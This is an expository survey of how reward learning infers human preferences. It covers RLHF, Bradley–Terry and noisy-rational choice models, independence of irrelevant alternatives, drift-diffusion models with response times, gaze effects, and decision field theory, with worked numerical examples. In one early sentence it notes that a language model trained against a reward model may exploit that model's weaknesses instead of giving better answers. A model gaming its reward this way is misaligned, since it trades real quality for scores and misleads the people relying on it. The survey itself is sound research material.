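# Cognitive models of deliberation and the inference of preferences from human behavior

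## How reward learning reads human choices

Reward learning uses people's choices, ratings or demonstrations to infer a numerical measure of what they want. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a goal directly. A robot that must cross a room without spoiling the rug needs a score to rank its possible routes, and a chatbot needs one to rank its possible answers by helpfulness. Few people could state such a score in advance, but most can show what they want or say which of two attempts they prefer. A learning program then infers a reward that would explain that behavior.

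Inferring preferences from choices requires a model of how people choose. Almost all reward learning uses the same simple model, in which people choose better options more often, with random error. Mathematical psychology has richer models, which describe how a decision unfolds over time and predict how long it takes, how the other available options affect it, and when a preference reverses. Whether reward learning should adopt them depends on what the simple model gets wrong and whether those errors affect the inferred reward.

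### Comparisons and demonstrations

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to either task's reward function. Non-experts compared pairs of short stretches of behavior and picked the one they preferred. This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard part of making chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask annotators, people who compare or rate AI outputs to produce training data, which of two answers to a prompt is better. From many such judgments they fit a reward model, a function that gives any answer a single score and is usually itself a modified language model. Finally, they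 use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward answers that score well.

Comparisons are attractive because people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* But mistakes in the reward model are harmful because developers train the language model to score well on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers add a penalty to keep the language model near its starting point. Without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

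Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, such as a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm, and looks for a reward under which that behavior would have been a good choice. Too many rewards meet this condition. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that infinitely many could explain an expert's behavior. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formal problem to Russell in 1998 and cites Ng and Russell's finding from 2000 that constant rewards solve it, because every behavior is optimal if every outcome is worth the same.

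Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out its steps. The program describes each trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, by features such as its length or the time it spends on the rug. It then chooses the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features and is otherwise as random as possible. In that distribution, the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Each feature has a weight, which is how much it counts toward the reward. The program compares the amount of each feature in the demonstrations with the amount its current weights predict, and adjusts the weights until the two agree.

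*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations. It treats a comparison as a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced. In the paper's example, a robot has to get to a goal near a rug. A person who prefers the route around the rug to the route across it reveals that crossing is bad, but nothing about the goal, since both routes end there. Someone who demonstrates the route around the rug also reveals that the goal is worth reaching, because some of the alternatives never get there. But nobody listed those alternatives, and the program may be wrong about which ones the person had in mind.

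### The noisy-rational formula

The shared formula is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational. When a person chooses from a set of options, the probability of choosing option x is proportional to exp(β × reward of x). Written out in full:

P(x) = exp(β·r(x)) / Σ exp(β·r(y)), where the sum runs over every option y in the set.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person's average reward is within some margin of the best available and that their choices are otherwise as random as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β.

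With only two options, A and B, the sum has two terms:

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic function of the difference in reward. Turned around, it converts a choice rate into a reward difference:

β·[r(A) − r(B)] = ln[P(A) / (1 − P(A))]

If annotators choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The scaled difference in reward is the natural logarithm of those odds, which is about 1. A rate of 50% would give 0, and 88% would give about 2.

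The 73% choice rate depends on the reward difference multiplied by β, so it fits a difference of 1 with β = 1 as well as a difference of 0.1 with β = 10. Choice rates for one pair therefore cannot separate how much people care from how carefully they choose, which is one reason for the interest in response times. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so pairwise data identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress.

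Annotators rarely judge the same two answers many times, so the reward model is trained on single judgments pooled across many prompts. For each comparison, training uses the model's current scores for the two answers to compute the probability of the annotator's choice. It then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### Where the model came from and why it stayed

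Bradley and Terry published the two-option formula in 1952. In 1959, Luce derived the version for any number of options from the axiom that, roughly, the relative odds of two alternatives stay the same when more alternatives become available (McFadden, 1976, *Quantal Choice Analysis*). Economists call this formula the logit model. In AI, several groups with different motivations converged on it within a few years of each other (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

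Much of the model's success comes from its convenience. The model has one free parameter. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. That problem is convex, so a standard optimizer cannot get stuck at a fit that is only locally best. Using a neural network as the reward model gives up convexity but keeps the same short loss function. Lambert reported in September 2026 that most preference tuning still used Bradley–Terry models. Few users treat the model as a description of human psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a tractable likelihood rather than a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

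Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work usually set β to 1 or some other fixed value, so they tested how this choice affects the inferred rewards. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through colored grids. The researchers estimated β from feedback based on a few known rewards, then used it to infer an unknown one. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated β gave much better rewards than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. With a high β, the program gives mistakes a low probability, so it treats each one as strong evidence for a wrong reward.

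Fitting β also helped when people deviated from the formula in systematic ways, and in a study with human participants. A more elaborate model of choice has to outperform this simple fix, not just the default β of 1.

### Three commitments

The formula holds only if people's errors depend on nothing but the difference in reward. Two answers that differ by one unit of reward must produce the same error rate whether they are one-line replies or forty-page proofs. The formula also requires that neither the other options nor the way of asking matters. People must reveal the same values whether they choose, rate or name a price, and regardless of which answer appears first on the screen. Preference reversals, in which changing the question changes which option people favor, violate this requirement.

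The requirement about other options is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it has a standard counterexample. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the version with buses. A commuter can go by car or by bus, both take equally long, and the model gives each a probability of one half. If the bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue, the model treats them as separate options of equal value and predicts one third each for the car, the red bus and the blue bus. But the paint gives drivers no reason to switch to the bus, so people would plausibly split one half for the car and one quarter for each color of bus.

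The error comes from the randomness in the model. One can derive the formula by adding an independent random amount to the value of each option and having the person choose the highest total. Adding a second bus then gives bus travel a second independent draw, even though whatever makes someone dislike the red bus that morning would count against the blue one too. McFadden gives the same example with a pony and two bicycles and credits the objection to Debreu in 1960. In 1978, Wise and Hausman's *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a model in which the random parts of similar options can be correlated.

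In reward learning, assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can reverse the inferred preference. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, consider a population in which 60% prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another. Annotators choose among two interchangeable messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its votes between the first two, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA then assigns the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If annotators had seen one message of each kind, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the popular kind would have received the higher reward.

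The same team then trained reward models on answers from two language models to a question about Oppenheimer, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. About 70% of the simulated choices went to GPT-4's own answers, regardless of how many were in the set. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in around 70% of tests. After training on sets of four, three of them from GPT-4, it did worse than chance. Vote splitting explains this result, because three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the other model's single answer. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, so it is weak evidence about people.

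This example gives only limited support for richer psychological models, for two reasons. First, most RLHF data consist of pairs, where votes cannot split in this way, and Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual pipeline. Second, everyone in their population is rational and consistent. The violation appears because the data pool people with different tastes, and a model that lets tastes differ would fix it without describing anyone's deliberation. The attraction and compromise effects that psychologists report are a harder case because the added option is not a mere duplicate.

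The other assumptions behind the logit formula may well fail more often than IIA. *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) derives the formula from a set of assumptions about choice and reviews the behavioral evidence on each. In Breitmoser's reading, violations of IIA come mainly from experiments designed to show the effect of similar options. In ordinary experiments, choices are affected by order, labels, position and defaults, and error depends on the range of outcomes at stake. If this is right, annotators who see only two answers at a time can still violate the assumptions that fail more often.

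### Predicting choices and recovering values

A process model describes the steps by which a person reaches a decision, not only which option the person chooses. The noisy-rational model is not a process model, because it gives the probability of each choice but does not describe attention, time or the order of thoughts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly says that Boltzmann rationality captures a failure to optimize the true reward but does not model how someone learns or explores.

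A process model could be used to predict what people will choose or to recover what they value, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. Suppose annotators would, on reflection, consider two answers equally good, but they pick the longer one 73% of the time because length looks like effort. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices predicts this rate perfectly, but it scores the longer answer 1 higher when the true difference in value is 0. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

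Breitmoser formally distinguishes a "choice utility," which reproduces a person's choices, from the true utility behind them. Luce's axiom, together with the condition that every option has some chance of being chosen, guarantees only that a choice utility exists. In 1974, McFadden linked choices to true utility by assuming that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their utilities. Breitmoser shows that this amounts to assuming the Bradley–Terry formula from the start. The method therefore assumes that values can be inferred from choices in this way, and choice data alone cannot confirm that assumption.

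Pukdee and colleagues show exactly what training produces when no set of scores can reproduce people's choices. It finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each at 73%. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives all three options the same score. If the data compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A scores highest and B lowest, although nobody's preferences have changed. The scores then partly reflect how often each pair was sampled.

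Better prediction could still lead to better estimates of people's values. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a model of people who make systematic errors, argues that a model that cannot explain behavior when the reward is known cannot infer the correct reward from behavior alone. The paper says its gains in prediction should also improve reward learning, but leaves testing this to future work. A test is necessary because, as in the example of the longer answers, a model can predict more accurately by treating a bias as part of the reward. Better prediction improves the estimate of people's values only if the model attributes the bias to another part of the decision and the data are sufficient to distinguish the bias from the reward.

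Researchers can check whether a model of choice infers the right reward only when the true reward is already known. Experimenters can arrange this by telling participants what to aim for, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they estimated β. When annotators judge essays or advice, nobody knows the true reward, and researchers may only be able to observe whether a model fits the choices better. Researchers therefore need evidence of when a richer model of choice improves the inferred reward, which is a narrower question than whether the noisy-rational model is true.

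## How the drift-diffusion model links choices to response times

In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough for one of them. Unlike the noisy-rational model, it predicts how long the decision takes as well as which option the person picks. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) traces the mathematics to Wald, who worked out in 1947 when to stop gathering data and settle on a hypothesis. Psychologists adopted it in the 1960s. They applied it first to perception tasks, in which participants identified sights or sounds, and later to choices between goods such as snacks.

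### From evidence to a decision

Suppose an annotator has to choose between answers A and B. Part of the response time goes on taking in the two answers and pressing a key. This part is the non-decision time. During the rest, evidence accumulates from a starting point of zero. At every moment it moves by a steady amount plus a random amount, so that after a time t it stands at

E(t) = v·t + W(t)

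The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for A over B, and modelers usually set it to the difference in value, r(A) − r(B). The random part W(t) is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose position after time t has mean 0 and variance t. The annotator chooses A if the evidence reaches a before −a, and B if it reaches −a first. The boundary a is the amount of evidence the annotator needs before deciding, so it measures caution.

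If A is better, v is positive and the evidence tends to climb toward a. But random noise can carry it to −a first, and then the annotator picks the worse answer. A higher boundary makes such mistakes rarer and decisions slower.

By convention, modelers set the variance of the noise to 1 per unit of time. They need to fix some scale because doubling the drift, the boundary and the size of the noise together would change neither the choices nor the response times. Drift therefore measures value relative to noise, so an annotator who barely follows a proof may have a low drift even if one answer is far better. Equating drift with the difference in value assumes that the evidence is equally clear for every pair and every person.

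### What choices leave out

Two formulas follow from this setup, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives both:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When v is 0, the mean decision time is a².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. If people decided exactly as the drift-diffusion model describes, the Bradley–Terry model would fit their choices perfectly. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to choices among more than two options. In its model, a person repeatedly compares their current favorite with a new option. If each comparison follows the drift-diffusion model and the person has time for enough of them, the final choices follow the noisy-rational formula.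 Adopting the drift-diffusion model therefore doesn't change the rewards inferred from choices alone, so any advantage must come from the response times.

The match gives the rationality parameter β a meaning, because an annotator who waits for twice as much evidence has twice the β. But Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices still determine only a product, in this case boundary times drift.

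Choices are also least informative when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 1, raising the drift from 2 to 3 makes the preference 50% stronger, but people choose the better option only slightly more often, 99.8% of the time instead of 98.2%. In 100 comparisons, they would make about two mistakes at the lower drift and most likely none at the higher one, a difference that chance could easily hide. Mean decision time, however, falls from 0.48 to 0.33.

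Single decision times are noisy too. Under the model, their standard deviations in this example are 0.32 and 0.19, more than half of each mean. Still, average times distinguish the two pairs after far fewer decisions than choice rates do. If both pairs have the same boundary and non-decision time, the difference in average times reaches two standard errors after about 25 decisions per pair, and the difference in choice rates after about 330.

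### Separating weak preference from caution

Suppose one person has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, and another has a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. The product is 1 in both cases, so both choose the better option 88% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model gives them the same scaled difference in reward. But the second person cares half as much about the difference and compensates by being more cautious, so they take 3.05 units of time on average, while the first takes 0.76.

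A simple identity connects the two kinds of data. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The mean choice is then P(A) − P(B), which equals tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

tanh(av) / [(a/v)·tanh(av)] = v/a

One can also derive the same ratio without the formulas. Evidence grows at an average rate of v, so its average at the moment of decision is v times the mean decision time. The evidence at that moment is always a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean choice. Setting the two expressions equal gives the ratio, which is 1 for the first person above and 0.25 for the second.

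If one person keeps the same boundary throughout, the ratio of drift to boundary is enough to compare preference strength across pairs, and several estimators of preferences from response times build on it. Comparing the ratio across people can mislead because their boundaries may differ. Suppose two people have equally strong preferences, each with a drift of 1, but their boundaries are 1 and 2. The more cautious person, whose boundary is 2, chooses the better option 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the other, so choices alone wrongly suggest that the cautious person has a stronger preference. The ratio is 0.5 for the cautious person and 1 for the other, which wrongly suggests that the cautious person has a weaker preference.

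Half the log-odds of the choices gives a·v, and the ratio gives v/a. Multiplying them yields v², and dividing the first by the second yields a², so drift and boundary can be recovered separately. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) describes this method, which requires enough data from each person or from people who share a boundary. When boundaries differ within an anonymous group, the 2026 paper's method for estimating a common boundary converges on the lowest boundary in the group rather than the average.

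The 2025 paper proves that the identity still holds if the model is changed so that the evidence starts at a random point, as long as the starting points average zero. An annotator's lean toward whichever answer is on the left therefore doesn't distort the ratio if the program shuffles the positions, but a constant lean toward one of the answers themselves would.

Non-decision time is more troublesome because a researcher observes only the total response time. Any non-decision time left in the denominator lowers the ratio, especially when decisions are fast. In the earlier example with a boundary of 1, the true ratios are 2 and 3. Leaving in a non-decision time of 0.3 reduces them to 1.23 and 1.58, so the stronger preference appears 28% stronger instead of 50%. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* assumes that non-decision time is constant for each person. That is plausible for pictures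 of snacks but much less so for written answers, because longer answers take longer to read.

### Boundaries that fall over time

With a constant boundary, decision time for a given pair of options does not depend on which one the person chooses, so mistakes should take as long as correct choices. A slow response would suggest a weak preference, but it would not indicate whether the choice was a mistake.

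In many experiments, incorrect choices take longer than correct ones. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove that under a drift-diffusion model, accuracy on a given pair of options falls with decision time if and only if the boundary falls. If v is the drift and a(t) is the boundary at time t, the odds that a decision made at time t is correct are exp(2v·a(t)) in the units used here. With a drift of 1 and a boundary that falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the earliest decisions are correct 95% of the time and the latest 73%.

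Fudenberg and colleagues explain falling boundaries as a sensible use of time. In their account, thinking has a constant cost per unit of time, and people stop when more thought is no longer worth it. The best stopping rule depends on what they know at the start. Suppose they know how much the options differ but not which is better. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, they can only put that down to noise, and the best boundary is constant. If they do not know the size of the difference, the same evidence suggests that the options are nearly equal. It then hardly matters which one they pick, so they should stop. The best boundary now shrinks toward zero, and the 2015 paper gives a close approximation:

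a(t) ≈ 1 / (2c·(t + α²/σ²))

In this formula, c is the cost of time, α is the noise in the evidence about each option, and σ is how widely the person expects the values of such options to vary. The exact boundary does not necessarily fall steadily to zero, so accuracy on a single pair does not necessarily fall steadily with response time either. Averaged over many decisions, however, accuracy does fall with response time if people have correct expectations about how much values vary. Quick decisions tend to come from easy pairs and from lucky runs of clear evidence. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends this result to people who also choose how to divide their attention between sources of information.

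When an experimenter sets the time at which people must answer, those given longer accumulate more evidence and choose more accurately. A slow response can therefore be a sign of extra information if the experimenter set the time, or of difficulty if the person did.

σ matters for inferring preferences. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches, even when the difference in utility is the same, because the values of apartments vary more. A program that inferred a weaker preference from the longer time would be wrong. Response times can be compared within one kind of decision, but perhaps not across different kinds, such as a question about medicine and a request for a limerick.

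The identity also fails if the boundaries drop during a decision. It follows from the argument from average evidence that the ratio then equals v divided by a weighted average of the boundary heights at which decisions ended. Decisions take longer when preferences are weak, so they end at lower heights, and the ratio overstates weak preferences relative to strong ones.

How much this matters depends on how steeply real boundaries fall. In data from a snack experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues found that their approximate boundary described more participants than a constant boundary or an exponentially falling one. The fit does not show that people stop optimally, because the same researchers prove that any boundary would be optimal under some cost of time, possibly one that changes from moment to moment. The theory is therefore testable only when combined with an assumption about that cost.

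### Where people look

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published the snack data in 2010 together with the attentional drift-diffusion model. Participants rated 70 foods on a scale from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. According to *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, they more often chose the item they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both equally.

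In the attentional model, the drift changes with each shift of gaze because people discount the option they are not looking at. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, give the equations:

looking left: v = d·(r(left) − θ·r(right))

looking right: v = d·(θ·r(left) − r(right))

The constant d converts ratings into drift. The discount θ lies between 0 and 1, and gaze has no effect when θ = 1. The best fit to the 2010 data had θ = 0.3, so the item not being looked at counted for only 30% of its value. With time in seconds and the noise scaled as before, d is about 0.32 and the boundary about 1.58.

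These numbers show how an option can look better merely because it was looked at longer. Suppose someone rates both snacks 5 and spends 60% of the time looking at the left one. Averaged over time, the drift is

0.32 × [0.6 × (5 − 1.5) + 0.4 × (1.5 − 5)] ≈ 0.22

Putting this average into the choice formula gives the left snack a 67% chance of being chosen. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices would assign it a higher reward, although the person likes both equally. If the person had looked at both for the same time, the left snack would have needed a rating about 1.1 points higher to be chosen that often. With the 60–40 split, a snack rated 5 that got 60% of the looking time would be chosen over a snack rated 6 slightly more than half the time.

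More data would not remove this bias if something other than value guides where people look. In the 2010 experiment, people looked first at the left item about 74% of the time. The length or layout of an answer might have a similar effect on annotators.

The discount also speeds up decisions between highly rated items. When both ratings are high, ignoring most of one item's value produces a large drift toward the other, so the model predicts faster decisions than between two mediocre items with the same difference in rating, and people do show this pattern. Because of the extra speed, an estimator based on v/a would overestimate how strongly people prefer one highly rated item to the other.

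If gaze affects choice as the model describes, a program that recorded gaze could estimate θ and correct for the bias. Researchers disagree about whether gaze works this way. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) manipulated attention in perceptual tasks in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* and found that choices shifted as the model predicts. But Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of consumer choices in which such manipulations typically moved choice rates by only about 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%. A 70% discount should produce a much larger shift.

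Zylberberg and colleagues also reanalyzed six food-choice studies and found that two of the model's predictions failed. Since θ multiplies value, the last look before a choice should matter more when both items have high ratings, but it did not. People who chose the item they had rated lower should also have looked at it longer than the other item by an unusually wide margin, but the margin was about the same as for other choices. The researchers propose that people often decide first and then look at the chosen item while their hand is still moving to the key. A model built on this idea passes both tests but understates how well the length of the first look predicts the choice, which suggests that gaze has some link to the decision before it is made. A model combining the two mechanisms did not fit all the data either.

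Another possibility is that long looks partly reflect value that the person has already noticed. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) calculates where a person should look to choose well, and finds that they should look at options whose value seems both high and uncertain. This model accounts for many features of gaze, but it fails the same two tests in the reanalysis.

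How a reward-learning program should use gaze data depends on the causal relationship between gaze and choice. If looking at an answer longer makes people choose it, correcting for gaze removes a bias, but if people look longer at an answer because they already prefer it, the correction removes part of the preference the program is trying to learn.

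## How models of deliberation handle several options and attributes

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options and gives each a single value. Many choices involve more options, and their attributes often conflict. A car buyer weighs quality against fuel economy, and an annotator weighs accuracy against length. In decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 for choices between two uncertain prospects, preferences build up as attention moves between such considerations. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) extended the theory to three or more options, to find a single explanation for three context effects, in which the other available options change how people choose between two.

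Suppose car A has better quality and car B has better economy. In the similarity effect, a new car much like A and about as good takes choices mostly from A, as with the red and blue buses. In the attraction effect, the new car is like A but slightly worse on both attributes. Hardly anyone picks this decoy, but adding it makes people choose A more often. In the compromise effect, people choose a car halfway between A and B more often when both A and B are available than its results against each alone would suggest.

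Different tastes within a population can produce the similarity effect, as in Xu and colleagues' example of vote splitting, but not the attraction effect. If every buyer had a fixed ranking of the cars, adding a decoy could not raise A's share.

### Attention, contrast and inhibition

Multialternative decision field theory runs in small steps of time. At each step, the person attends to one attribute, picked at random with fixed probabilities, and compares each option's score on it with the average score of the others. The difference is the option's valence, its momentary advantage or disadvantage. Preferences then update by

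P(t+1) = S·P(t) + V(t+1)

P(t) lists the current preference for each option, V(t+1) lists the new valences, and S is a table of feedback strengths. The diagonal entries of S set how much of each preference carries over to the next step. They are usually a little below 1, so older impressions fade. The other entries are zero or negative, and the negative ones make options inhibit each other, more strongly the more similar they are. The person chooses either the option with the highest preference when time runs out or the first option whose preference reaches a boundary.

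Suppose the scores for quality and economy are (3, 1) for A, (1, 3) for B and (2.5, 0.5) for the decoy D. A's valence is 3 − (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25 while the person thinks about quality, and 1 − (3 + 0.5)/2 = −0.75 while they think about economy. With equal attention to both, the mean valence is 0.25 for A and B, and −0.5 for D.

Now set the self-feedback to 0.95 and the inhibition to 0.05 between A and D, with none between the other pairs. Preferences start at zero, so after one step their averages equal the mean valences. After two steps they are

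A: 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × (−0.5) + 0.25 = 0.5125

B: 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.4875

A leads B even though the person values the two cars equally. D's preference is negative, and inhibition multiplies it by a negative weight, so the effect on A is positive. B is too different from D to benefit. A's average lead grows from 0.025 after two steps to 0.07 after three and 0.14 after four.

In the drift-diffusion model, extra deliberation makes people more accurate. In Roe and colleagues' model, it also gives the decoy more time to affect the choice, so they predict a weaker attraction effect under time pressure. Telling annotators to take their time would not remove this kind of bias.

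With the round numbers above, the lead would grow forever because the gap between A and D never fades. Roe and colleagues prevent this by requiring every eigenvalue of S to be smaller than 1 in magnitude. For the same three cars, they set self-feedback to 0.94 and inhibition to 0.025 between A and D and 0.001 between dissimilar cars. With equal attention to both attributes, they calculate that the decoy raises A's share of choices from 50% to 69%. Without inhibition, the decoy does not change A's share.

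The other two effects come from fluctuations in attention. A and its near-duplicate both gain whenever the person thinks about quality, so they lead at the same moments and split the choices made then. B is the only car that gains when the person thinks about economy. In Roe and colleagues' calculation, adding the near-duplicate reduces A's share from 55% to 33%, but B's only from 45% to 43%. A compromise car is similar enough to both extremes to inhibit each one, so the extremes tend to rise and fall together and also split choices.

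### What a noisy-rational learner would infer

A is chosen 69% of the time and B at most 31%. From these choices, a program that assumes the noisy-rational model infers that A's reward is higher than B's by at least ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8, in units scaled by β, when the two rewards are actually equal.

The error also carries over to choices without a decoy. Suppose the program models reward as a weighted sum of quality and economy. A has 2 points more quality than B and 2 points less economy, so to produce a gap of 0.8, the weight on quality must exceed the weight on economy by 0.4. Between new cars with scores of (5, 1) and (1, 5), the program would predict a gap of 1.6 and an 83% share for the first, although the person is indifferent. No one could detect the mistake from the data on the first three cars, because two weights can fit the relative shares of three options exactly. If half the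 choices had a decoy next to B instead, the two errors would cancel and the program would give A and B the same reward.

Decision field theory also predicts distortions in pairs without a decoy, the usual format in RLHF. For example, a car T with scores of (1.1, 2.5) is much like B but slightly worse overall. With equal attention to both attributes, A and B each beat T by an average of 0.2. As attention moves, B's advantage over T varies only between −0.1 and 0.5, while A's varies between −1.5 and 1.9. The comparison between A and T is therefore much noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.7 instead of 0.3.

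Assuming nearly equal attention, Roe and colleagues calculate that people choose B over T 99% of the time and A over T 77% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two pairs would put B 4.6 above T and A 1.2 above T, and would therefore predict that people choose B over A 97% of the time. But in Roe and colleagues' calculation, people choose A over B 55% of the time. Mellers and Biagini reported reversals of this kind in 1994, so Roe and colleagues' prediction has some experimental support.

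A program that infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose can overestimate it when the options are easy to compare. For example, an annotator will almost always prefer a draft with a typo corrected over the same draft with the typo left in, but may choose much less consistently between a bold answer and a careful one, even if more is at stake. The program would then wrongly infer that the typo matters more.

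Response times could help in this case. If old preferences did not fade and the boundary were the same for every pair, the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time would still measure the average advantage, however noisy the comparison. By this measure, A and B would be about equally far above T. In decision field theory, however, preferences do fade, so the ratio is inaccurate by an amount that depends on how fast they fade.

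### Attention as a measure of value

To learn values from such a model, a program has to decide which of the model's parameters describe what the person wants. Roe and colleagues point out that the attribute scores and the average attention to each attribute also appear in the classic theory of weighted utility. If attention stays fixed and the feedback and leftover noise are set to zero, the model ranks options the same way that theory does. On this reading, the person's values are the scores weighted by average attention. The feedback table, the noise and any initial leaning toward an option describe how the person deliberates, and the program should discard them after fitting.

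Inferring preferences from these models is weakest where it relies on attention, because people can attend to an attribute more without valuing it more. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) use decision field theory to help an artificial agent balance competing goals. They give the example of a student in a cafeteria who attends to taste with probability 0.55 and to health with probability 0.45, and they interpret this as taste mattering slightly more. But Roe and colleagues note that advertisers try to draw attention to whatever favors their product. If a dessert poster makes the student think about taste more often, the attention probability rises even if the student cares no more about taste than before. A program that treats attention as value would count the poster's influence as part of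 the student's preferences.

Different combinations of attention and attribute scores can also produce the same average valences. For example, attending to an attribute half as often while doubling the differences between options on it leaves the averages unchanged. Only the size of the fluctuations changes, so researchers need a good model of the noise to distinguish the effects of attention from those of attribute scores.

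### Loss aversion in the leaky competing accumulator

In *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, Usher and McClelland criticize the part of the theory that produces the attraction effect. Roe and colleagues never specify how inhibition declines with distance, and they use the same inhibition value, 0.025, for near-duplicates and for a compromise car much farther from A. The similarity effect is strongest when inhibition is weak, but the compromise effect needs strong inhibition, so a single rule might not reproduce both at realistic sizes. The boost from a negative preference is also hard to reconcile with the fact that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. In a network with many suppressed options, those options would all start to excite each other.

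Their alternative, the leaky competing accumulator, keeps the shifting attention and the fading of old information. Each option has an activation that cannot fall below zero, and all options inhibit each other equally. The context effects come mainly from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages of the same size. The person compares each option with every other one on the attribute they are attending to. An advantage of size x adds ln(1 + x) to the option's input, and a disadvantage of size x subtracts ln(1 + x) + [ln(1 + x)]².

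Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.85 on quality and 0.15 on economy, B scores 0.15 and 0.85, and the decoy D scores 0.8 and 0.1. Comparing A with B lowers both of their average inputs by the same amount. A is better than D by 0.05 on both attributes, which adds about 0.049 to A's average input. B is better than D by 0.75 on economy and worse by 0.65 on quality, but the disadvantage gets extra weight, so the comparison lowers B's average input by 0.096. A's average input therefore exceeds B's by about 0.145. Most of that gap comes from the reduction in B's input, whereas in decision field theory the decoy raises A's input.

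The attribute scores and average attention again describe the person's values, though the same doubt about attention applies. The rate of fading, the inhibition and the noise describe the deliberation process. Loss aversion is harder to classify. Usher and McClelland include it partly because it explains why people tend to keep what they have. In an experiment by Knetsch, about 90% of participants who received a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other item, while those who chose freely split almost evenly between the two. Someone who gives up a mug really loses it, and if this hurts, the reward should arguably include that pain.

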